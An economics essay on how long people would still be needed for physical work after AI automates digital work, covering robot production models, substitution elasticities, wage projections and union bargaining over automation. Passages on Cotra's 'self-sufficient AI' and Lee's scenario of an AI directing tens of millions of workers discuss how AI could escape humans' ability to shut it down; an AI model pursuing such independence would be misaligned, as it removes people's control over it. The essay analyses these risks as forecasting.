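The full model covers 71 sectors of the US economy and keeps consumption from falling. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's economy makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors, because it is already large and power stations are expensive. If firms reinvested half of all output, ran their equipment around the clock and needed half a year to build new plants, energy production would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. If they reinvested 30% and needed a year to build, the first doubling would take nearly seven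 years.

With equipment running around the clock, the model reaches about 20 million robots by year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. Denain and Rivière estimate that, after a surge in demand, the supply of reducers could support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. Binder finds the model's figures broadly consistent with this estimate, but the comparison doesn't test the model's biggest assumption, that robots can already do everything. The model covers the time needed to build enough machines, but leaves out most of the time needed to invent them or persuade people to use them. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show such an expansion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

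Binder does not expect the build-out to eliminate factory jobs at first. Investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction labour, idle plants would reopen, and more people might take factory work while the boom lasted.

### People working under AI direction

In an essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect AI to change manual work well before robots take it over. They sketch three stages: AI directs people who do the physical work, then robots run factories that build more robots, and eventually microscopic machines do the building.

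AI would guide each worker, perhaps through a phone's camera and microphone. It would also redesign the work of whole factories and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. Many of the workers would be former office staff whose digital work AI had taken over. All this could spread fast because it needs better software but not better robots.

Hadshar and Davidson think physical output could rise about tenfold, and could do so "within a few years" according to a summary of *The Industrial Explosion*. They multiply three gains to get this figure. Bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best would roughly double output, running every firm as well as the top ones would triple it, and moving people out of office work would double it again.

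The last of these is about the most that American figures allow. If physical tasks take up 45% of working time, moving everyone into them full-time would multiply manual labour by 2.2. The gain would be much smaller in a poor country where most people already work with their hands. The threefold gain from better management is more doubtful, because top firms may also have better machines or products, which advice would not give their rivals. A tenfold rise in house-building would need far more bricks as well as faster bricklayers. Hadshar and Davidson call their essay a rough research note.

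If directed workers did become several times more productive, the gap might last longer, since robots would have to compete with better workers. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through directed workers a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He estimates that it would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

Hadshar and Davidson estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year, though they say a few years in one passage of their appendix. The most recent doubling took six years. One of their methods compares what a robot earns with what it costs. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But robots that doubled every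 five months would need new factories within weeks, so Hadshar and Davidson lengthen the estimate to one or two years before allowing for savings on human planning and management.

A second method gives a similar answer. The equipment and buildings in American manufacturing are worth about twice the value the sector adds each year. If the sector made only equipment and buildings, it could duplicate what it has in about two years, or less with better management. Both methods assume that AI can already control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

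### AI that needs nobody

People would still be doing some physical work when the gap ended. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a milestone at which AI would no longer depend on that work. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves after every human had died.

The post, which first appeared in Planned Obsolescence, describes what AI would need to do to be self-sufficient. Robots would have to maintain the grid and the data centres, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips and build new power stations. AI would also have to cope with pollution, shortages and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Being able to do all this would not be enough, because if people died while they were still running the power stations, the robots to replace them might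 not exist. Cotra thinks AI could be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten, by early 2036.

Self-sufficient AI could arrive after the gap closes, because it requires machines to do every task in its supply chain, including the awkward repairs that are hardest for robots. But it could also arrive before then, because it doesn't require machines to wash patients, cook meals or fix roofs, and those jobs employ many people.

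Lee gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that AI companies would have trained their systems on those jobs beforehand, since chip production already limits those companies and automating it would pay well. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar work from books and by trial and error.

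Lee is not sure that replacing a chip factory's staff would bring a large financial gain. It would save their salaries but might not make the factory run much faster, and he suspects that the routine tasks are already automated. Cotra answers that the gain would come from opening more factories, which are hard to staff outside Taiwan. That seems right, but it also shows that her forecast depends heavily on AI learning from the experts while they are still there to teach it.

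Cotra and Lee also differ on adoption. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. Cotra argues that AI companies sell few regulated consumer products, already automate as much of their own research as they can, and could buy or build any part of the supply chain that moved too slowly. This argument is more convincing for chip design than for copper mines. Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines, which Lee considers further off.

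Cotra would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, which somewhat supports Cotra's view. But Lee also cares about cost and repairs, and these robots mostly perform at shows or collect data, which is little evidence of how they would last in a factory.

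Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, and wants researchers to map exactly where those people are needed. Most people could lose their leverage long before that number reaches zero. If AI needed only a few thousand people, a small group of volunteers or captives could supply the labour, and everyone else could no longer shut it down by refusing to work.

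### What could shorten or lengthen the interval

Robots that build robots could shorten the gap most. Denain and Rivière leave this out of their numbers because it would matter only after factories had delivered the first large batches of robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that Tesla and Figure both plan production lines with robots working on them, so it may begin on a small scale soon. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion of robot production 2 to 10 times faster than any past expansion.

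Firms could also stop copying methods designed for people. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that today's factories economise on labour because it is expensive, and make room for the workers they need. Removing both constraints would let production grow faster than in Binder's main model, which assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017.

Energy could slow the wider build-out, but running the robots would use fairly little of it. Todd estimates that Tesla's Optimus uses about 0.3 kilowatts, so the 800 million robots in the worked example would draw 240 gigawatts, roughly the output of 240 large nuclear reactors, excluding the data centres that might control them. Binder calculates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double its output about every two years instead of every year. New designs might ease that limit. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism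 Debates* describes Binder's plan for a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

Regulation could lengthen the gap a lot in some places. Binder argues that no government could stop the build-out for long, because robot factories would move to another state or country and make it rich. This is a good argument about factories, which can serve customers from anywhere, but it is much weaker for work that has to happen where the customer is. If a country allowed only licensed people to wire houses or look after the elderly, robots across the border could not do those jobs, however cheap they were.

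Binder also treats delays from slow adoption as negligible compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That makes sense for estimating the date of an industrial expansion, but not for estimating the length of the gap, which starts only once AI can do most digital work. If building enough robots took four years, another five years of hesitation by hospitals, builders and households would more than double the time people were still needed.

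## What happens to output and wages if only digital work is automated?

While only digital work is automated, tasks such as drawing up wiring plans and cost estimates could become very cheap, but electricians would still be needed on site. They might grow rich, or their wages might become a minor expense in an economy that runs mostly on software. The outcome depends largely on how well digital work can substitute for physical work.

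### How well one kind of work can replace another

Economists measure how easily firms can substitute one kind of work for the other with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. If digital work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms raise the ratio of digital to physical work they use by about $\sigma$%. When $\sigma$ is below 1, this increase is too small to offset the lower price, so digital work's share of total spending falls. Its share rises when $\sigma$ is above 1 and stays the same when $\sigma$ is exactly 1.

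Farming shrank as a share of the economy when machines made food cheap. British textiles went the other way during the Industrial Revolution, because power looms and spinning machines cut the price of cloth and the industry grew into a key part of the economy. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI asks which of the two digital work would resemble, using a standard production function:

$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

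Here $Y$ is output, $R$ the amount of remote-doable work, $N$ the amount of all other work and $A$ general productivity. If $R$ and $N$ both start at 1, the weight $\alpha$ is remote-doable work's initial share of income.

Barnett sets $\alpha$ at 0.34, the share of tasks he found could be done remotely. He then multiplies $R$ by 100 to 1,000 and assumes that half the people who lose digital jobs move into physical ones. Increasing $R$ that much would take billions of digital workers. He estimates ten billion of them, running all the time, would need the computing power of 250 million Nvidia H100 chips, which he thinks the world could have in the early 2030s.

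US output roughly doubles if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if $\sigma$ is 10. Spread over a decade, that would mean growth of about 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second. Barnett thinks a tenfold increase is probable and does not rule out a hundredfold one, partly because AI could also speed up research, which the formula leaves out.

Almost all of the difference comes from $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, output can never pass about 1.9 times today's level, however much digital work AI supplies, because physical work runs short. When $\sigma$ is 10, output has no ceiling, and a hundredfold increase in digital work raises it 31-fold, while a thousandfold increase raises it about 300-fold.

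### Is the elasticity high or low?

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity is the COVID-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work within weeks, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have happened because millions of people stopped working altogether. Output should have collapsed if remote and in-person work were mainly complements. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gives a $\sigma$ of 12.9, although Barnett has little confidence in the exact number.

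I think this test has a basic flaw.

An accountant who took a laptop home in April 2020 did the same work as in March. This shows that accounting can be done outside the office, but not that more accounting can make up for less plumbing. Meanwhile, much of the physical work that everyone else relied on, such as farming, deliveries and nursing, continued.

Barnett considers a version of this objection: output may have held up because a large share of work had been digital all along, rather than because digital work replaced physical work. He replies that automating digital work would have a very large effect either way. This reply is fair for output, but the two explanations have nearly opposite implications for physical workers' pay.

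Official output figures may also have missed a fall in quality, such as when doctors saw patients by video. For schools, the clearest case, Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite research showing that lockdowns harmed pupils' results and that American school districts with virtual teaching did significantly worse. They conclude that lessons need both good materials and a teacher in the room.

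Barnett's second piece of evidence is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lie between 1 and 3, but that the true value may be nearer 4 because lower estimates are more likely to be published. However, skilled work is not the same as digital work, since nurses and surgeons are skilled but do physical work. Graduates can also stack shelves when a shop is short of staff, which software cannot do. And the studies cover fairly modest changes in the mix of workers, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a hundredfold increase in one kind of work.

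Barnett uses food as a pessimistic comparison. More housing or transport does nothing for someone who is starving, and economists often set the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods at around 0.5. He treats this as a lower bound for digital and physical work, but the elasticity there could be lower. For example, a new house needs both a wiring plan and a certain length of cable, and drawing more plans doesn't reduce the amount of cable needed.

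An elasticity of 10 seems far too high for changes this large. With $\sigma$ at 10 and a hundred times as much digital work, the formula gives output 30 times today's even if $N$ is zero, meaning that nobody farms, builds, nurses or drives. The elasticity may well be high for the first replacements, such as video appointments for minor complaints, and much lower once only tasks such as surgery and bed-making are left.

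Kording and Marinescu, a neuroscientist and an economist, assume that digital and physical work are complements ($\sigma$ below 1). As Kording told Penn Today, "we kind of need actual stuff." They take their value of $\sigma$ from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing. They also point out that computing costs fell enormously in the 1990s and 2000s, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth. Computers could do far fewer tasks then, so this is only weak evidence about AI that can do most digital work.

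For very large increases in digital work, a value below 1 therefore seems more plausible than 10. Output could still more than double, because AI could also invent better tools and methods for physical workers, which would appear in the formula as a rise in $A$.

### What physical workers would earn

Barnett does not work out wages, but his formula implies them if firms pay workers what an extra unit of their work adds to output. With output and both inputs indexed to 1 at the start, and $A$ unchanged, the physical wage changes by a factor of

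$$\left(\frac{Y}{N}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Suppose 34 of every 100 workers do digital work and the other 66 do physical work. AI multiplies digital work by 100, and 17 of the 34 move into physical jobs. Physical work then rises from 66 to 83, or by a factor of 1.26. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is $-1$ and

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26} \approx 1.90$$

The physical wage rises by a factor of $(1.90/1.26)^2$, or about 2.3. The same steps give the other rows of the table below, which shows output and wages as multiples of their starting levels.

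| Elasticity | Output | Physical wage | Physical workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 99% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 66% |
| 4 | 26 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10 | 31 | 1.4 | 4% |

Wages rise in every row, and they rise most in the middle of the range. At 0.5, physical workers receive nearly all the income, but the economy doesn't grow much. At 10, the economy grows enormously but depends little on their work.

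Tasks are a poor measure of income, so $\alpha$ can instead be set to 0.46, the share of wages that Dingel and Neiman found in jobs that can be done remotely. This changes the size of the gains but not the pattern. Those jobs were 37% of the total, so moving half of the people who hold them into physical work increases physical work by a factor of 1.29. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, output rises 2.4-fold, the physical wage rises 3.4-fold, and the physical workers' share is again 99%. With $\sigma$ at 10, output rises 43-fold, the physical wage rises 1.4-fold, and the physical workers' share is 2%.

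Physical workers' wages can rise while their share of income shrinks toward zero, because the rest of the economy can grow faster than their total pay. In the 34% example, physical workers start with 0.66 of an economy whose size is 1. With $\sigma$ at 10, there are 1.26 times as many of them, each earning 1.38 times as much, so together they earn about 1.15, which is more than all workers earned before. But the economy has grown to 31, and the owners of the AI receive the other 30.

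Labour's share can collapse well before AI can do every job. In this example, it is down to 4% while people still do two-thirds of the kinds of task in the economy. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), by contrast, states that the share collapses only if AI can eventually do every job.

The share also indicates how much output physical workers could withhold. If half of them stopped working, output would fall by half when $\sigma$ is 0.5, but by only about 2% when $\sigma$ is 10.

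### Why workers might want AI to be much better than they are

A hundredfold increase in digital work is a generous assumption, and the results look worse if AI only takes over the work people used to do. If $R$ is 1 instead of 100, the amount of digital work stays the same while half the displaced workers move into physical jobs. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, output still rises, but the physical wage falls by 16% and the total pay of all workers falls by 30%.

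This supports the main claim of AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), that workers should hope AI far outperforms them wherever it outperforms them at all. If a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, it replaces the worker without lowering the product's price much. But if the machine is vastly better, the product becomes almost free, and people spend what they save on things that still need human labour.

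In the essay's example, a pound of maize kernels costs about 10 cents at the farm gate, while a pound of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for storing, processing, transporting and selling the corn, much of which still takes human labour. Farming employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Computers are also everywhere, but businesses spend only about 4% of national output on computer equipment and software.

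How much better AI has to be for total pay to return to its old level depends on the elasticity. In the 34% example with $\sigma$ at 0.5, pay recovers once AI supplies about 1.7 times as much digital work as people used to. With $\sigma$ at 10, AI has to supply about 23 times as much. The maize argument also assumes that the price of AI's output will collapse, which happens only when $\sigma$ is fairly low. With $\sigma$ at 10, the price of digital work never falls by more than about 11%, because firms keep substituting it for physical work.

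Some workers would lose out despite the average gains. In these examples, half the people who lose digital jobs find no other work, and with Dingel and Neiman's figures that half is nearly a fifth of the workforce. The other half move to physical jobs, so their income depends on what those jobs pay. Digital jobs pay about 45% more than physical ones today, so if $\sigma$ were 10 and physical wages rose by 42%, an office worker who switched would earn slightly less than before. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, the same person would earn more than twice as much. Both comparisons assume that a former accountant could earn an experienced electrician's wage, but most would start as trainees.

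The speed of automation also matters, because someone who loses a job in a year when few others do has a much better chance of finding another than someone who loses it along with a third of the country. AI Frontiers describes the Captain Swing riots of 1830, when English farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Areas with plenty of other jobs saw few riots or none.

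### Crowded trades and scarce machines

Barnett's formula overstates how easily physical trades can absorb newcomers. When digital work is plentiful, adding 25% more physical workers barely lowers their wage in the formula, because it leaves out the vans, tools and buildings they would have to share. In practice, a builder who hires twice as many people without buying more equipment will not get twice as much done.

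Kording and Marinescu include this equipment in their model. They divide the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, each with its own capital, and let workers move freely between the two. As AI takes over more tasks in the intelligence sector, workers move into the physical one. In their main simulation, wages first rise because AI makes the whole economy more productive, then fall as too many people compete for physical work. More AI then raises wages again, but by less and less.

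Wages do not have to fall. In the simulation, if the stock of AI doubles every six months while automation proceeds, wages rise throughout and then level off. Many of the simulation's settings are illustrative, so the shape of the wage path is more informative than the exact wage levels. The two researchers suggest investing in physical capital to keep wages up, since people who move into physical jobs need capital to work with.

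Adding capital can even reverse Barnett's result for wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI lowers labour's share if the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers the wage only if it is above about 3. Between those values, wages rise while labour's share falls. Above 3, AI substitutes so closely for workers that adding more of it has much the same effect as adding workers, and leaves less capital for each person. This elasticity is between AI and all labour, so the thresholds do not apply directly to physical workers. But they suggest that with an elasticity as high as 10, even the modest wage rise in the table might not happen.

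Wages could also slump if automation arrives faster than investment. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates a sudden wave of automation, for instance of cognitive jobs, that leaves a long tail of harder tasks to people. Wages collapse at first because many people compete for the remaining tasks and there are too few machines to make labour scarce. Once investment catches up, labour becomes scarce again and wages rise in line with output. Both this model and the example with $R$ at 1 describe an economy in which AI has taken the jobs but does not yet produce much more than people did. This could happen early in the interval and might last until firms had built enough data centres, tools and factories.

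### When computing can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where wages would go if AI could eventually do every job. He assumes that every kind of work has a finite cost in computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical work, that cost includes the energy to run the machines. Writing $c$ for the computing needed to match one person, the amount of a given kind of work is

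$$X = L + \frac{Q}{c}$$

where $L$ is the number of people doing it and $Q$ the computing power devoted to it.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work unless the price of that work rises for ever. He suggests it may include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and feeding people. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality or crafts, can stay the same size while the economy grows. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, because a fixed number of people cannot keep up with computing power that grows for ever. People may keep some supplementary work, since computing power has better uses.

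At that point, nobody can earn more than it costs to replace them. If matching an accountant takes ten units of computing power and each unit rents for $5,000 a year, no firm will pay the accountant more than $50,000. Better computers do not raise that ceiling, so wages stop growing with the economy. Labour's share of income can be no larger than

$$\frac{H}{Q + H}$$

where $Q$ is now all the computing power in the economy and $H$ is the computing power it would take to match all human work. As $Q$ grows, this share falls towards zero.

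Restrepo puts a human brain at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second and all the world's computers at about $10^{21}$. Eight billion brains would perform roughly $10^{26}$ to $10^{28}$, so computing power would have to grow at least 100,000-fold to match them. He cites an estimate that computing power could reach $10^{54}$ in the very long run.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI. His reasoning is that a small group could set up a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce. If that made them better off, a competitive economy would already be organised that way, so they must earn at least as much in the AI economy. He accepts that the argument weakens if the zone also needs land, energy or materials, because the group would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

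Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Moving from partial to full automation could still lower pay. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, as happened to inventory clerks. They also think scarce minerals could limit growth even if labour did not.

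Their other objection is that computing power may not keep growing so fast. The chip performance a dollar buys improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. One of their examples is out of date. In 2025 the best AI scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, which they took as a sign that some tasks might need vastly more computing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. A better example is a study of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper than automation for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

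In Restrepo's account of the transition, wages adjust gradually if computing power is the limit, but change suddenly if the limit is knowing how to automate a task. In the second case, people whose work AI cannot yet do earn a large premium because they are scarce, and lose it abruptly when AI can do the last of their tasks. An electrician, for example, could do very well for a decade and then take a sharp pay cut.

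Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, already sees a similar premium in the building trades. Workers on American data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other projects, and some electricians earn $260,000. However, the rush to build data centres raises builders' pay as any construction boom does, so these premiums would have appeared even if the AI inside had not replaced any workers.

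High wages for physical work would also speed up the automation that ends them. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham relays the point that as long as human wages are significant, someone has a reason to automate the work. If physical wages rose 2.3-fold, the robot that would pay for itself in five months at today's wages would do so in about two.

### If physical work stays expensive to automate

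Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one of Restrepo's assumptions. He supposes that physical tasks need far more computing power than cognitive ones, and that machines may never be able to do some essential physical tasks at all. Output depends on both kinds of work:

$$Y = A X_c^{1-\beta} X_p^{\beta}$$

If AI does all the cognitive work $X_c$ and people do all the physical work $X_p$, labour's share settles at $\beta$ and stays there no matter how much computing power grows.

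That result depends on the elasticity $\sigma$ as well as on the difficulty of physical work. Bara's formula is the case where $\sigma$ equals 1, the only value at which shares never change. If $\sigma$ were higher, labour's share would fall towards zero even if no robot ever learned to do the essential physical tasks. If it were lower, the share would rise towards 100%.

Bara also gives an example in which replacing an hour of human cognitive work takes $10^{14}$ computing operations and replacing an hour of physical work takes $10^{21}$. The world starts with enough computing capacity for $10^{22}$ operations a year, and that capacity grows by about 22% annually. AI could then do all the digital work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

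Two of these assumptions are hard to defend. Korinek and Suh report that the computing used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, much faster than 22% a year, though the world's total stock of computing power may not necessarily grow at the same rate. Bara's workforce also supplies only a billion hours a year, the equivalent of 500,000 full-time workers. The table shows the results with faster growth, and with 3.6 billion workers at 2,000 hours each.

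| Assumptions | Years to digital | Years to physical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bara's own | 11.5 | 92 | 81 |
| Computing doubles every six months | 1.7 | 13 | 12 |
| 3.6 billion workers | 56 | 137 | 81 |
| Both changes | 8.1 | 20 | 12 |

A larger workforce delays both dates equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. The gap depends only on how fast computing power grows and how much more of it physical work needs than digital work. Bara puts this ratio at ten million.

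The starting figure is doubtful too. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing power as about $10^{22}$ operations a second, but the example uses the same number for a whole year. If the per-second figure is right, the example understates computing power by a factor of about 32 million. Even with 3.6 billion workers, the world would already have more than enough for all digital work, and with doubling every six months it would have enough for physical work in about seven years. Yet AI still cannot do most digital work. Either cognitive work needs far more computing power than Bara assumes, or something other than computing power limits AI.

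We can therefore infer very little from the dates about when robots will replace physical workers. The dates also don't include the time it takes to build the robots.

In a discussion of Restrepo's paper on empiricrafting, two economists judged that labour's share would probably stay above zero for centuries because some human work is hard to replace for social or physical reasons. This is a cautious claim, since a share of 1% would satisfy it. One economist gave a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and the other declined to guess.

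### Labour's share today

American workers' share of business output outside farming had already fallen to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives 66.2% for late 1960, using the same kind of measure. AI Frontiers puts labour's share today at two-thirds, well above the official figure.

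A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all US income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which this share falls below half.

AI cannot have caused most of the decline in labour's share of US income. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its start to 2001, more than 20 years before ChatGPT (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). But the latest figures do show pay rising while labour's share falls. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.4% and real hourly pay by 0.7%.

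The wage example also needs correcting in light of these figures. Barnett's formula includes only two kinds of work, so it starts with all income going to workers, but owners of buildings, machines and companies already receive about 47%. If those owners kept that share and the rest were divided as in the 34% example, physical workers would receive about 52% of all income with $\sigma$ at 0.5, and about 2% with $\sigma$ at 10.

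## How much bargaining power would workers keep?

The wage calculations so far assume that employers pay people what an extra hour of their work adds to output. Pay also depends on what workers can do to an employer who refuses to raise it. American dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a promised 62% raise, although an hour of their work added no more to output than it had before the strike.

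### Scarcity and stoppage

Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguishes associational power, which workers get by organising, through unions or parties for example, from structural power, which they have simply because of their place in the economy. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power if an employer cannot easily replace them, because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live for a while without wages. They have workplace bargaining power if a stoppage by a few of them halts the work of many others. Plainer names for these two kinds are scarcity power and stoppage power.

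An electrician in a town with few electricians has scarcity power and can charge a lot, but taking a week off delays only a few kitchen projects. A crane operator at a container port may be easier to replace in the long run, but a walkout by the port's operators can leave factories hundreds of miles away without parts.

A change in technology can reduce one kind of power and increase the other. The assembly line made craft skills obsolete and let car makers hire people with no industrial experience, which weakened workers' scarcity power. But a small group of workers at one point on the line could now stop a whole plant, and a strike at a plant that made a key part could stop the whole company. Silver notes that many observers expected the assembly line to destroy the labour movement, and changed their minds only after unions had organised the car plants. Just-in-time production, in which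 factories keep few spare parts, can make employers even more vulnerable to strikes.

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall described the conditions under which a small group of workers can raise its pay a lot. His example was plasterers, who do best if nobody else can do the plastering, buyers will pay more for the house, plastering is a small part of the cost, and the other trades and suppliers will accept less rather than see work stop. If plasterers' wages are 3% of the cost of a house, doubling them raises that cost by only 3%. People who wire data centres are in a similar position, since the chips inside cost far more than the cabling.

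### What office workers would lose

AI that can do an office job removes the worker's scarcity power. Less capable AI may remove stoppage power earlier, because an employer can get through a strike if the AI keeps urgent work moving for a few weeks. In November 2026, the best agent completed about 40% of freelance projects acceptably. An agent like that could not replace a design department, but it might let a firm finish some of its orders during a dispute and postpone the rest.

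Some digital workers would keep their bargaining power longer, such as those who control access to a company's systems or whose signatures are required by law. The people who build AI have also had unusual power. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days. The threat worked because a rival could hire them and OpenAI could not replace them, which would no longer be true if AI could do their research.

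The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is the best-known case of digital workers bargaining over AI. About 11,500 writers stopped work for 148 days. In the three-year agreement that followed, studios promised not to treat AI as a writer or use its text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts.

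The writers won these terms when AI could not yet write a script a studio would want to film. Physical workers also helped them. Many drivers and crew members refused to cross picket lines, which closed sets, and actors began their own strike in July. The case shows that digital workers can win limits on AI while studios still need them, but it is weak evidence that they could do so later.

Not all physical workers would be in a strong position either. The table applies Silver's distinction to several groups during the interval. Its ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

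| Group | Scarcity power | Stoppage power |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff whose work AI can do | Low | Low once AI can cover the urgent work |
| Dockworkers | Moderate, since others could learn the job | High |
| Chip-plant technicians | High, since much of their knowledge is unwritten | High |
| Data-centre electricians | High during the building boom | High until the building is finished |
| Home care aides | Limited by what clients and governments will pay | Low, and the harm falls on clients |

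### What the dockworkers won

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts. Its 2024 strike was the first along both coasts since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The resulting contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports (FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*). Fortune (2025) reports that nearly 99% of those voting approved it, and that the top hourly rate will rise from $39 to $63 over six years. That is a raise of about 62%, or 8% a year. Employers had offered nearly 50% before the strike, so striking added about 12 percentage points, and the threat of a strike had probably raised the earlier offer too.

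The union got less of what it wanted on automation. Its president, Harold Daggett, had demanded a contract with no automation or semi-automation at all, The Spokesman-Review reported. The ban on full automation was not new either, since the ILA had negotiated it in 2018. The text of the contract, published by the employers' alliance USMX, includes these terms until the end of September 2030:

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals, use equipment with no human involvement, or operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely.
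- They may install new yard cranes, which stack containers, and operate them remotely. Each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.
- Before introducing other new technology, they must negotiate staffing and job protections. If talks fail, an arbitrator decides.
- A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work.

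The ban on full automation still allows yard cranes that employers call semi-automated, though the ILA says these cranes already do 95% of their work automatically. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has. The union also cannot block new technology indefinitely. The contract allows 120 days for local talks, 30 for a joint committee, 30 to reach arbitration and 30 for a decision after the hearing, so an employer could get a decision in about seven months plus the length of the hearing. The dockworkers mainly secured a job attached to each new machine, for six years.

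Employers argue that the machines create work. In USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), they describe a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes. Their argument is plausible for ports with no spare land, though some of the extra cargo may have come from other terminals.

Another clause, more relevant to digital work, bars employers from using automation or AI for clerical functions, which include recording containers, planning how to load ships and keeping time sheets. Software could do much of this work. The clerks belong to the same union as the crane operators, which gives them protection that most office workers lack. The clause also sends new clerical technology to the joint committee, so the ban may not be absolute. Even so, it shows how people in digital jobs could benefit from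 the power of people in physical jobs to stop work.

### Hyundai's union and the humanoid robots

Hyundai Motor, which owns Atlas maker Boston Dynamics, plans to put humanoid robots to work at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. Its South Korean union responded in January 2026 that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites without an agreement" (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, 2026).

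The union could do damage. Its strikes that summer included the first full-day walkout in ten years. Each worker was out for 60 hours in total, which disrupted production for 120 hours because the plants run two shifts. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives industry estimates of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales, or about 58 million won for each of the union's nearly 40,000 members.

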